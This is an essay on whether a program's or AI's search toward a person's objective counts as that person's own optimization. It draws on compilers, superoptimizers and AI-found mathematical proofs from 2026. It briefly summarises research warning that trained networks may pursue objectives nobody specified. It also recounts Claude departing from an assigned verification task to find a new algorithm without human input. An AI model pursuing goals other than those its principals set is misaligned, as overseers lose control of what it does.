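# Whether an AI's search toward a human's objective counts as the human's own optimization

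## What it means for a search to be someone's own

Optimization, in computing and engineering, means finding, among many possible things, one that does well by some standard. People often have machines do this. A driver asks a navigation program for a route, a school asks for a timetable, or an engineer asks for the lightest bracket that will bear a certain load. In each case, a person states an objective, which is the condition or score used to judge results. Software then searches by considering or generating candidates, and returns one that meets the objective or scores well on it for the person to use. The question of whether the result is the person's own goes back, through Alan Turing, to Ada Lovelace's notes on a computing machine that nobody had yet built.

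The driver has a parcel to deliver by nine. Ten junctions lie ahead with two ways to go at each, which makes 1,024 possible routes. Suppose 64 of them would get her there in time. The program returns one of the 64, and she drives it.

The tool view holds that this search was the driver's own optimization, because her objective supplied the direction and the program supplied only the ability to get there. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the "standard model" of AI in terms that fit this view: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". He traces the idea to Aristotle, for whom people take their ends as given and deliberate about means. The best evidence for the tool view is that the same program, unaltered, takes the driver somewhere else when she types in a different address. The program did settle things she never thought about, but a defender can reply that her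 own mind does too, since she doesn't choose which streets come to mind when she plans a route unaided. If a selection process she didn't observe were enough to make the result someone else's, few of her ideas would be her own.

The gap-filling view holds that a search is not wholly the person's own where it settles choices that the person never made or endorsed. Gap-filling means settling, during a search, features that the objective left open. Sixty-three other routes would have met the driver's condition, and the program's output depended on a choice among routes that she did not make. The strongest argument for the view comes from Russell himself, who writes that outside artificial settings such as a Go board, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. Russell (2014) had earlier made the sharper claim, in *Of myths and moonshine*, that when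 an objective depends on only some of the variables in play, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values, and the outcome may be very bad if anyone cares about one of those.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this is not obviously true. It is likely when maximizing pushes variables to values that would not occur naturally, but much less clear when they need only take plausible values. The driver's request is milder because "by nine" puts little pressure on other variables, whereas "as fast as possible" might send her speeding through residential streets. But the gap-filling view does not depend on extreme values, because even an ordinary route is one she did not pick.

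### Two accounts of optimization

Judging between these views requires some idea of what optimization is, and researchers have not agreed on one. Dovetail reports in *Defining optimization* that people feel they know optimization when they see it, but that it has been hard to define exactly.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by some preference ordering and finds the fraction that rank at least as high as the one achieved. The base-two logarithm of the inverse of that fraction gives the optimization power in bits, so each additional bit means the fraction is half as large. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight rank at least that high, which gives 2 bits.

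The figure depends on which outcomes one counts as possible and how likely one takes each to be by default. A reader commenting on the review pointed out that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. The same reader objected that the measure depends only on where the world ended up, not on how it got there, and this is the more serious objection for the question of ownership. The driver's figure would be the same if she had traced the route on a paper map or if a passenger had guessed it, so Yudkowsky's account measures how small a target was hit without identifying who hit it.

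*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a more recent definition that separates an optimizer's aim from its power. An optimizer takes a starting probability distribution over states of the world, a function g that scores those states, and a number k for optimizing power. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k rises the expected score never falls, and as k goes to infinity the probability gathers where g is large. This notation suits the view that the AI is a tool, since the human would supply g and the program would supply k. In the paper, however, g belongs to an AI agent that acquired it in training. The conditions also do not determine how the probability divides among states that score equally well.

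*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of Flint's examples is a few lines of code that find the square root of two. The code holds a guess, x, which starts at 1.0, and an objective, (x² − 2)², which is smallest when x² is exactly two. It computes the slope of the objective at the current guess, 4x(x² − 2), which is −4 at 1.0. It then subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess, which gives 1.004, and repeats until the slope is practically zero. If someone changes the guess to 1.2 or 3 in mid-run, the loop still ends at 1.41421356, whereas most programs go wrong if someone overwrites a variable while they are running.

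Flint doesn't discuss what happens when the first guess is −1. The loop then ends at −1.41421356, whose square is also two. The function gives both roots the same score, so the sign of the guess decides which one the program returns. A tie-breaking rule is whatever in a search procedure decides which of the equally good candidates it returns, whether or not anyone designed it to. In this program, the tie-breaking rule is the line that sets the first guess, though few programmers would think of that line as a decision about the answer.

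We can draw the boundary of the optimizing system around the computer alone, or widen it to include the person who asked for the square root. The narrow boundary fits Flint's remark that people can use their own agency to tip the world into a basin, meaning a region from which it will run on toward the target, "and then let go". The wider system can absorb disturbances that the computer alone cannot. If someone changes the 2 in the objective to a 3 while the code is running, the computer will settle on the square root of three, but a person who is paying attention will see 1.73, know that it is wrong and run the program again. By Flint's standard of robustness, then, she belongs inside the system for as long as she would notice and correct an error. This supports the tool view only for users who would do so, and many users of navigation programs would not.

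Flint doubts that we can also identify which part of a system does the optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but he argues that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A review appended to his essay objects that his definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer toward its goal in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The driver can do this but the square-root loop cannot, so it may be easier to distinguish the parts of such a system than Flint allows.

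Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, do name the part. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally, through possible outputs or plans for example, for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. What the system brings about is beside the point. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. A human designer searched through possible tools and came up with the cap, so the designer was the optimizer and the cap is only a thing optimized. (Flint also rules out the cap, on the ground that it never brings back water that has escaped.)

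The search behind the bottle cap is easy to attribute, because it took place only in a person's head. A navigation program is harder, because programmers optimized it but it also runs a search, using an objective stored in its memory. The tool view therefore has to claim that one optimizer can be another's instrument, which is a stronger claim than that software is a complicated bottle cap. It also requires the objective inside the machine to be the one the person stated. With machine learning, the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if training produces a network that itself runs a search, the network will use whatever objective happened to do well in training, which no programmer will have specified.

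### The acceptable set

The driver's 64 routes are the acceptable set, meaning all the candidates that satisfy the stated objective equally well. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, Ashby (1956) worked out how several selectors can share a selection of this kind. He measured selection by how much it reduces the number of possibilities, using a logarithmic scale so that the amounts from each stage can be added. Picking one card out of 52 takes 5.7 bits. If one person supplies 2 bits and another supplies 3, the missing 0.7 still has to come from somewhere, though not necessarily from a person. In Ashby's example, a husband rules that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest to his wife, who may narrow the field to two models and then spin a coin to choose between them.

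The driver's objective cuts 1,024 routes to 64, a factor of 16, which is 4 bits. The search procedure supplies the other 6 bits by selecting one of the 64. Perhaps it returns the first acceptable route it reaches, which depends on the order in which someone entered the roads. Yudkowsky's measure, applied to her stated objective, includes only the 4 bits, because all 64 routes rank equally and the target is 64 in 1,024 whichever one she gets.

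The driver's 40% and the program's 60% depend on the set of possibilities one starts from, so it would be a mistake to read them as shares of ownership. In one of his exercises, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is about 50,000 bits if the stamp is treated as 15,000 printed dots, each at any one of ten intensities, but only about 1.6 bits if it is treated as the Queen's choice from three submitted designs. Similarly, if the driver's candidates also recorded which lane she took on each stretch of road, the program's share would grow, but she would notice no difference.

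Bits also differ in how much anyone cares about them. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that will save or destroy the world, depending on its setting. Forcing it to the right setting takes one bit, and by the second law of thermodynamics one bit of disorder must then go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. People care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon. Nobody may care about any of the driver's 6 bits either. But if 32 of the 64 routes run past a primary school just as the children arrive, one of those bits matters to the parents, even if it doesn't matter to her. In that case her objective was underspecified, meaning that its acceptable set held candidates that differ in ways someone cares about. If she had also required the route to avoid the school, her objective would have settled 5 bits and left 5 to the search.

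It also matters whether the tie-breaking rule is random. For Ashby, a factor is random if it has no correlation with the system under study, so even the fixed digits of π could be used to lay out an agricultural trial. A tie-breaking rule that is random in this sense leaves the school to chance, but one that regularly favours small streets does not, even if nobody intended it to favour them. In a trained model, this kind of regular favouring comes from inductive bias, the systematic tendency of a learning system to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

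### Five senses of "own"

The tool view and the gap-filling view often disagree because "own" can mean several different relations between a person and a result. At least five are worth distinguishing: direction, control, endorsement, achievement and answerability.

Direction depends on who set the objective. The driver typed in the address and the deadline, so the tool view is strongest on this point. But if the program's makers decided that the "best" route means the fastest, and she never looked at the setting, a little of the direction belongs to them.

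Control depends on whether the result would have changed had the person wanted something else. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, requires a measure of power to track "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to make outcomes different, regardless of how good the available outcomes are. His example is also a driver, who asks an assistant for directions, finds them usually right and stops checking. A year later the driver has the same goals but follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone. In Oberman's model, a fraction ε of a person's behaviour follows the advice. Each message can close part of the gap between ε and 1, and ε falls back with disuse. If every message closes a tenth of the gap and ε never falls back, it climbs from zero to 0.19 after two messages and to about 0.88 after twenty. Oberman calls this a caricature, and it leaves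 out the driver who infers from an odd turn that there must be traffic ahead and finds another way round. It still shows how a person can lose control of a search that remains directed at their goals.

When the objective leaves something open, controlling the search also requires a way for the person's preferences to reach the program. If the first driver had privately wanted to avoid the school, the program would have chosen the same route unless she had mentioned it or the program had asked.

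Endorsement means that the person intended or accepted the result. The driver intended to arrive by nine but had no particular route in mind. She may accept the route on the screen, which is enough for most purposes. How much her acceptance counts depends on how much she knew when she gave it and whether she already had a settled preference to compare the route with. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that human goals are under-determined and open to influence, and that it is very hard to draw a principled line between counselling people and manipulating them. If the program sends a driver with no opinion about scenery along the coast road and she finds that she likes the coast, it is hard to say whether the program satisfied a preference she already had or gave her a new one.

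Achievement is about who gets the credit for finding the result, and stating an objective earns little of it. Someone who types in "the number whose square is two" has specified everything about the answer except its sign, but has not worked out any of its digits. The bit count misses this because it measures how far the objective narrows the possibilities, not who narrowed them. Ashby thought that problem solving was largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection, and concluded that machines could amplify intellectual power much as cranes amplify strength. He held that the crane's designer is right to see no real amplification, since coal or oil does the lifting and the operator is like a small boy whose father performs all his feats of strength for him, but that the man on the quayside with a locomotive to unload is also right to see the amplification as real. Yudkowsky sees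 a similar duality in Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its programmers did their optimization work once, while the program had to optimize each game individually.

Answerability is about who must answer for the result, especially when it goes wrong. If the route takes the van the wrong way down a one-way street, the police will expect the driver to answer for it, though she neither found the route nor intended that turn. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* suggests that people assign responsibility by tracing an act back to somebody's will. When Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it, the pressing seems to be Bob's doing. The essay questions whether this way of assigning responsibility has an exact definition, since it treats a person's will as having no earlier cause. In the driver's case, the tracing leads to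 her deadline, a mapping company's data and an order of roads that nobody chose, rather than to someone who, like Bob, intended the act.

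## Calculators and compilers

Ada Lovelace stated the tool view in 1843, in her notes to a memoir on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," she wrote. She saw it as a way to help people use what they already knew. A century later the physicist Douglas Hartree made much the same point about electronic computers in a letter to *The Times*, and in 1949 he quoted Lovelace in support of it, as *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts.

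In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had no evidence for claiming more for the engine. He then took up a stronger version of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, largely because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that two voltages were the same, then forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from a creative act of his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that finding anything surprising requires such an act, even something in a book.

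None of this refutes Lovelace, who never claimed that people foresee the results. In another of her notes she wrote that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided that someone knew the series of operations to go through. She hoped it would settle figures on which astronomers disagreed, such as the coefficients for irregularities in the moon's motion. Turing provides a good example of a result that someone fully ordered but did not foresee. He wrote every instruction in a small program for the Manchester computer that, given one sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. He wanted to show how hard it can be to discover the laws behind a machine's behaviour.

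Turing's reply is stronger as a point about achievement. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that a person who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, which leads people to think there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". If working them out is worth something, then whoever or whatever does it has done part of the job. But in a remark quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing also said that arranging a learning machine's experiences so that it grew into a form someone had intended would be cheating, almost like having a man inside the machine.

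A pocket calculator fits Lovelace's description best. The acceptable set for 37 × 48 contains only the correct product, and the user has done everything except the multiplying. Even the square-root key allows only one answer, because by convention the symbol means the positive root.

Rounding is the exception. A calculator set to two decimal places has to show 0.125 as either 0.13 or 0.12, depending on whether it rounds halves up or to the nearest even digit, and few people know which rule theirs follows. The difference rarely matters for one sum, but a shop that rounds up a thousand bills, each ending in exactly half a penny, will collect £5 more than the exact total. Under the even-digit rule, the increases and decreases would roughly cancel.

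### How a compiler chooses

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions that a processor can execute. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) divides the work into four phases. The compiler first splits the text into words and symbols and arranges them in a tree that shows the program's structure. It then checks the tree against the rules of the language. Next it translates the tree into an intermediate code, which it analyses and rewrites, often many times, to make the program faster or smaller. Finally it turns the intermediate code into machine instructions.

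A compiler searches when it rewrites a program. The C standard requires the compiled program to match the source only in its observable behaviour, broadly what it writes to files and exchanges with its user, so the compiler can change the steps in between. If the source contains a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 100, the compiled program may just contain the answer, 5,050. The compiler only has to meet the condition implied by the programmer's instructions, even though they look like a list of orders. (In declarative languages, programmers write the conditions directly.) Any machine program with the same observable behaviour is acceptable, and the compiler looks for a fast one.

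Lovelace wrote that almost every computation allows many arrangements of its operations, and that one essential aim is to choose an arrangement that takes the least time. She seems to have expected a person to make this choice.

Compilers run dozens of passes, each of which looks for one sort of improvement, and they rely on rules of thumb rather than trying every arrangement. Two widely used compiler systems, gcc and LLVM, use a function's length and how often it runs to help determine whether to copy its body into the place that calls it, a choice that people usually have no reason to care about.

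### The deleted check

Some operations are undefined in C, which means that if a program performs one, the standard places no requirement on what happens next. *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on ARM chips and 1 on x86 chips. Requiring either answer would slow down the other chip, so the C standard leaves the case undefined and makes the programmer responsible for avoiding it. A compiler can then assume the case never arises.

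The programmer would often welcome this. Suppose she writes x × 2 ÷ 2, and x is 1.5 billion. Doubling x exceeds what an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold. On most machines the result wraps round to a negative number, and halving that gives −647,483,648. Because C leaves this overflow undefined, the compiler may replace the whole expression with x, which is quicker and gives the answer she would expect from school arithmetic.

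In 2009 the same freedom created a security hole in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The code for a virtual network device used a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. One line read data through the pointer, and a later line stopped with an error if the pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. The programmer should have put the check first. Reading through a null pointer is undefined in C, so gcc assumed from the first line that the pointer was not null and deleted the check.

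The mistake would usually have done little harm, because a null pointer leads to address zero, and the kernel normally blocks access to that address and ends any process that tries. But an attacker could first make the address accessible. The check would then have been the last defence, and without it the attacker could gain privileges on the machine.

In the LLVM Project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #2/3* (2011), the compiler developer Chris Lattner describes a simplified version of this bug in which the program never uses the data it reads in the first line. If the compiler removes unused reads before it looks for redundant checks, it loses the evidence about the pointer and keeps the check. If it makes the two passes in the opposite order, it removes both the check and the read. Both outputs are valid translations of the source, so the order of the passes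 is a tie-breaking rule. The people who set that order are unlikely to have had this or any other particular check in mind.

Wang and colleagues measured how common such code is by comparing C as the standard defines it with what they call C*, which is C as many programmers wrongly believe it to be. In C*, for example, an overflowing integer always wraps round. C* in effect represents what the programmer thought she had asked for. The standard lets a compiler rewrite a program if, for every input, either the new version gives the same result as the old one or the old one did something undefined. Code is "unstable" if some rewrite of it would be legal in C but not in C*.

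The tool STACK runs an optimizer under each set of rules and reports code that only the real rules allow it to change. A March 2013 run on the Debian collection of free software found unstable code in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++, about 40%. That figure counts packages with code that a compiler could legally change, so the number of programs that really went wrong would be lower. Of STACK's 68 reports for the database program Postgres, nine were bugs that its developers quickly fixed after seeing how to crash the server, 29 were checks that two commercial compilers already discarded, 26 were checks that none of the compilers in the study yet removed, and four were harmless redundancies.

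### The key left in memory

D'Silva and colleagues describe a function that reads a secret key, uses it, and then sets the variable that held it to zero so that nobody can find the key in memory later. Because nothing reads the variable afterward, compiler writers call that last step a dead store. When optimization is on, gcc removes dead stores by default, so the program runs slightly faster but the key stays in memory.

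Unlike the kernel programmer, this one hasn't made a mistake. Every statement in the function has a defined meaning, and researchers have formally proved that removing dead stores is correct, in the sense that the program still computes the same thing. But the C standard generally doesn't cover what remains in memory afterwards, or how much time and power the program uses, so the compiler can remove a line whose only purpose was to change what remains in memory. Russell's warning about variables missing from an objective applies here, although nothing goes to an extreme value and the key just stays in memory.

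Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that an efficient procedure can decide whether a compiler's removal of dead stores preserves a program's results, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the removal has introduced a new leak. They offer an approximate method that avoids new leaks.

Programmers can also protect the line themselves. Microsoft's libraries include a memory-wiping function that the compiler will not remove, and C has a keyword, `volatile`, for variables that the compiler must not optimize in this way. D'Silva and colleagues think this a poor solution, because programmers have to treat the compiler as an adversary and know its internal workings. They add that programmers often misunderstand `volatile` and that compiler writers have implemented it incorrectly.

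### Searching for whole programs

An ordinary compiler edits the code it receives, whereas a superoptimizer searches for a replacement from scratch. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes one that takes a short machine-language program and tries every sequence of permitted instructions, shortest first, until one gives the same outputs. For the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero, a standard C compiler produced nine instructions, and clever programmers could manage with six. The search found a version with four, with none of the comparisons and jumps that most people would use.

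Another of the superoptimizer's programs converts two-digit numbers to ordinary binary. Computers sometimes store the digits of a number such as 47 separately, and the result, read as ordinary binary, is 4 × 16 + 7, or 71. The natural way to convert it is to extract the 4, multiply it by ten and add the 7. The superoptimizer's program instead subtracts six times the first digit from the whole, which gives 71 − 24, or 47. Massalin was surprised at how short the program was, and explains what it computes in a few lines of algebra.

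This result supports one part of Lovelace's note, since Massalin knew how to order the machine to carry out the search. It counts against her claim that the engine had no power to anticipate "any analytical relations or truths", because the machine produced a small piece of algebra that nobody had put into it. The algebra was already implicit in the rules of arithmetic, as a defender of Lovelace could point out, but that would be equally true if Massalin had found the shortcut by hand.

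The gap-filling view gives less reason to object here than in the kernel case. All the acceptable programs have the same outputs and the same length, and which one the machine prints depends on the order in which it generates candidates. The programs may still differ in speed or readability, but few users would mind. So the user can fairly say the result is what she asked for, although she did none of the searching.

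That depends on the machine having searched for the right thing. Massalin's program tested its candidates on sample inputs. For signum, it used −1000, 0, 456 and then every whole number from −1024 to 1024, so a candidate that failed only at 5,000 would have passed. An earlier version proved that a candidate was equivalent to the original program, but it could test only about 40 candidates a second, while the later version could test 50,000. Massalin gave up the proofs and inspected the winning programs by hand, which was practical because they had only about 4 to 13 instructions, and had not yet found a wrong one. Inspecting a program this way endorses it much more fully than most compiler output is endorsed, since hardly anyone reads compiler output.

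Exhaustive search has remained limited to short sequences of instructions. Granlund and Kenner (1992) adapted Massalin's idea for gcc in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*. According to GNU's notes on its superoptimizer, the practical limit is about five instructions, and the longest sequence it ever generated, of seven, took several weeks. More recent tools apply the idea to other kinds of code. Souper works on LLVM's intermediate code, and slumps uses Souper to improve programs in WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run.

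### Accepting the standard

Compiler developers answer complaints about missing checks and unwiped keys by arguing that the programmer agreed to the result, since she chose to write in C and its public standard permits everything the compiler did. In July 2009, one user insisted on a mailing list that the kernel's missing check was a compiler bug whatever the standard allowed. Eager (2009), a compiler developer, replied in *Linux "NULL pointer dereferece" in the News* that the user had misunderstood how compilers decide what they may change. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that compiler developers still expect users to follow the specification strictly and understand all its assumptions, while users may wrongly believe that their code is secure.

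The reply is quite strong for the kernel. According to the gcc manual, which Red Hat (2009) quotes in its record of the bug, the compiler deletes such checks because it assumes that reading through a null pointer would already have halted the program. The manual warned that this is not true in some environments and named the setting that turns the deletion off. That same month Greg KH (2009), a kernel maintainer, circulated *Add -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks to gcc CFLAGS*, a patch that applied the setting to the kernel. The kernel's developers had therefore been given notice of the deletion and a way to refuse it, and they refused it once they saw what the default could do.

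But accepting a rule most convincingly means accepting its results when a person has some idea what they might be. Someone who enters a raffle accepts whichever ticket wins because she knows the possible outcomes. The C standard, however, sets no limit on what may follow an undefined operation. Programmers also get little warning. In *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #3/3*, the last post in the LLVM series, Lattner explains that compilers constantly rely on the assumption that undefined operations won't occur, even in code that has no bug, so most warnings would be false alarms. A useful warning might have to explain that the compiler found something undefined, in code that might never run, after copying functions into one another through three levels and proving that 13 pointers never overlap.

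The standard permits a range of choices, and the people who write the compiler decide among them. According to Lattner, LLVM takes much less liberty than the standard allows. For example, when a C++ program requested memory for an array, LLVM's compiler, clang, added a check against a dangerous overflow that gcc at the time left out. Both compilers complied with the standard, so the program a user received depended on the people who wrote her compiler.

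Programmers' reactions to a result are better evidence of what they endorse than their acceptance of the standard. Developers confirmed and fixed 161 bugs that STACK had found, which suggests that they had not wanted what the code could do. They made the fixes in their own source code, so they also seem to have accepted responsibility for it. Accepting the standard therefore does more to establish that programmers are answerable for a result than that they endorse it. A programmer can endorse the general policy of letting the compiler speed up her code, and would welcome most of its rewrites if she saw them, without endorsing the one that leaves her key in memory.

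Whether the policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks is debatable. D'Silva and colleagues note that programs can run about five times slower without any optimization. But optimizations based on undefined behaviour may contribute much less to speed. Popescu, of the Politehnica University of Bucharest, argues that they make operating systems such as OpenBSD only slightly faster.

Compilers can also change after a programmer has chosen to rely on them. When Wang and colleagues tried six sample checks on 12 compilers, they found that newer versions of gcc and clang discarded more of them than older versions did. Some compilers discarded checks even at the lowest optimization setting, so the Postgres developers' precaution of turning the setting down was unreliable. Wang and colleagues sent no patches for the 26 Postgres checks that no compiler in the study yet discarded, because the developers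 had been hesitant to fix even the checks that existing compilers were already discarding.

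## Mathematical proofs found by AI

A mathematician who asks for a proof can specify her objective more completely than a C programmer can. If she states her theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, any proof that passes the check establishes what she stated.

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. She writes this statement in Lean, with definitions of any terms that Lean's library lacks. A person or a program then searches for a proof, a series of steps that each follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. Testing every n up to a million would not pass, because it leaves out the larger numbers. Massalin's superoptimizer, by contrast, accepted programs after testing them on only some inputs.

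The acceptable set includes at least two short proofs and any number of clumsier ones. One short proof rewrites the expression as n(n + 1), which is even because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Another starts at 0 and shows that moving from n to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1), which is always even. If she only wants to know that the theorem is true, it makes no difference which proof she gets.

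### Three results from 2026

AI systems settled several well-known problems in 2026, and people contributed to the solutions in very different ways. In the three cases below, Lean was used only at the end, to translate a written proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars, as one of its Millennium Prizes, for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Two of the four official versions of the problem call for a proof that flows stay smooth, and the other two call for a proof that they can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

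According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers had a new model start work on all the open Millennium problems on September 1, with separate groups of agents working on the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents then settled an easier question, about fluids without viscosity. The researchers gave that result to the Navier–Stokes groups and moved agents there from the other problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can form a vortex that speeds up without limit. The Lean version of the proof took another 17 hours.

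*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* lists OpenAI as its only author. OpenAI credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system" and describes the milestone as substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers. The company does not intend to claim the prize. Quanta Magazine instead divided the credit between mathematicians at OpenAI and autonomous agents "under their direction".

The second result is in number theory. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in number systems that include a square root such as √−5, where 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly it fails. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made a family of predictions about class groups. One concerns the elements that give the identity when five copies of them are combined. They predicted that the average number of such elements, across the systems built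 on square roots of negative numbers, is exactly 2.

Google DeepMind posted a proof of this case in December 2026. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the lab credited the initial discovery and the later advances to Cogentic, a system of many AI agents, working under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes this guidance. The agents first improved an upper limit on the average that had stood for 26 years, and then showed that the average stays bounded. The research team then pushed them to find the exact value. Pagano worked out the central idea only afterwards, by studying the finished proof.

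People contributed least to the discovery in the third case. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. A related problem, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network (APSP), takes about n³. Computer scientists had conjectured that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first reduction would save about 1% of the steps, and the method's overhead is enormous, so the result's importance lies in refuting the conjectures.

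An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of the company's model, Claude, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, in a session with "no human input". Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. They are the paper's only authors and take full responsibility for it, but they write in the abstract that Claude "discovered the algorithm".

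It is hard to say who directed that search. Verifying a construction can include discovering that its main assumption is weak, so the employee could say the model did half of what they asked. But nobody in the session asked for a refutation of the 3SUM conjecture. If anyone had that aim, it was the researchers who had published the conjecture years earlier for others to test.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

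Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been using AI on the same family of problems and had proved that a fluid without viscosity can reach infinite speed under a smooth force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on Navier–Stokes, learned of the pair's work, and then concentrated on forcing, a part of the Clay problem that people often ignored. The pair had done some of their work in Codex, and *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports their view that this work may have influenced OpenAI's result without attribution. Buckmaster said at the time that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data. According to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers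 can safely use the big labs' tools on unpublished discoveries.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says it realized only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely. It also says the two proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the forced problem without viscosity, and says it offered to make a joint announcement with them.

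Two of the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem allow a force, and OpenAI gave its agents all four, so it isn't surprising that some of them tried using a force. That does not explain why the successful effort used one. The earlier result that OpenAI gives as its reason for concentrating on Navier–Stokes involved no force. Checking the proof in Lean can't explain the choice either, because Lean tests only whether each step follows, regardless of where the idea came from.

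Choosing the two forced versions out of four takes only one bit on Ashby's scale, but that bit could greatly reduce the searching needed. The choice also rests on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who originally developed the forcing approach that the AI used, according to Scientific American. Suggesting a promising method is part of solving a problem, which is why people are arguing over who suggested this one.

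### Posing a problem and solving it

Choosing a problem earns a different kind of credit from solving it. The Clay Institute set the objective that OpenAI's agents met, but no one thinks this entitles the institute to the million-dollar prize it offered for a solution.

Cohen and Lenstra supplied an objective and also predicted the answer. Ellenberg (2026), in *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics*, explains that they based their conjectures on experimental data and wrote in the first sentence of their paper that proofs "seem out of reach at present". Mathematicians have named the conjectures after them but have not credited them with proofs that others found later.

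The tool view is right about direction here, because the agents were trying to prove exactly what Cohen and Lenstra had predicted. But the proof isn't Cohen and Lenstra's achievement, because they didn't find it. The gap-filling view can't explain this, since any valid proof gives them what they asked for and Cogentic settled nothing against their wishes. Someone can set the whole direction of a search and have no complaint about the result, yet have little claim to the solution.

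People who say "I worked it out" after using a calculator are claiming credit for knowing what to multiply, and few would expect praise for the multiplication itself. A defender of the tool view might cite the phrase, but it doesn't show that the user did the calculator's work. If finding proofs became equally routine, mathematicians might come to value the choice of problem more and the proof less, but choosing a problem and proving the result would still be distinct contributions.

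### The builders and operators

If the people who posed the problem did not find the proof, perhaps those who built or ran the search deserve the credit. The argument for crediting operators is fairly strong in the Navier–Stokes case. OpenAI's researchers decided when to abandon other problems, which results to pass on and how to combine the groups' ideas. The agents might not have found the proof if the researchers had decided differently. Pagano and his colleagues can make a similar claim for pressing on to the exact value. The Anthropic employee's claim is much weaker, because the choice of task led to the 3SUM result only by accident.

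Money also complicates the operators' claim. Axios reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars", and few mathematicians could have gotten the same result from the same decisions. In November 2026 Alpöge released an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, Persiflage (2026) considers him perhaps the most adept individual at getting AI to prove new theorems, but doesn't know how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

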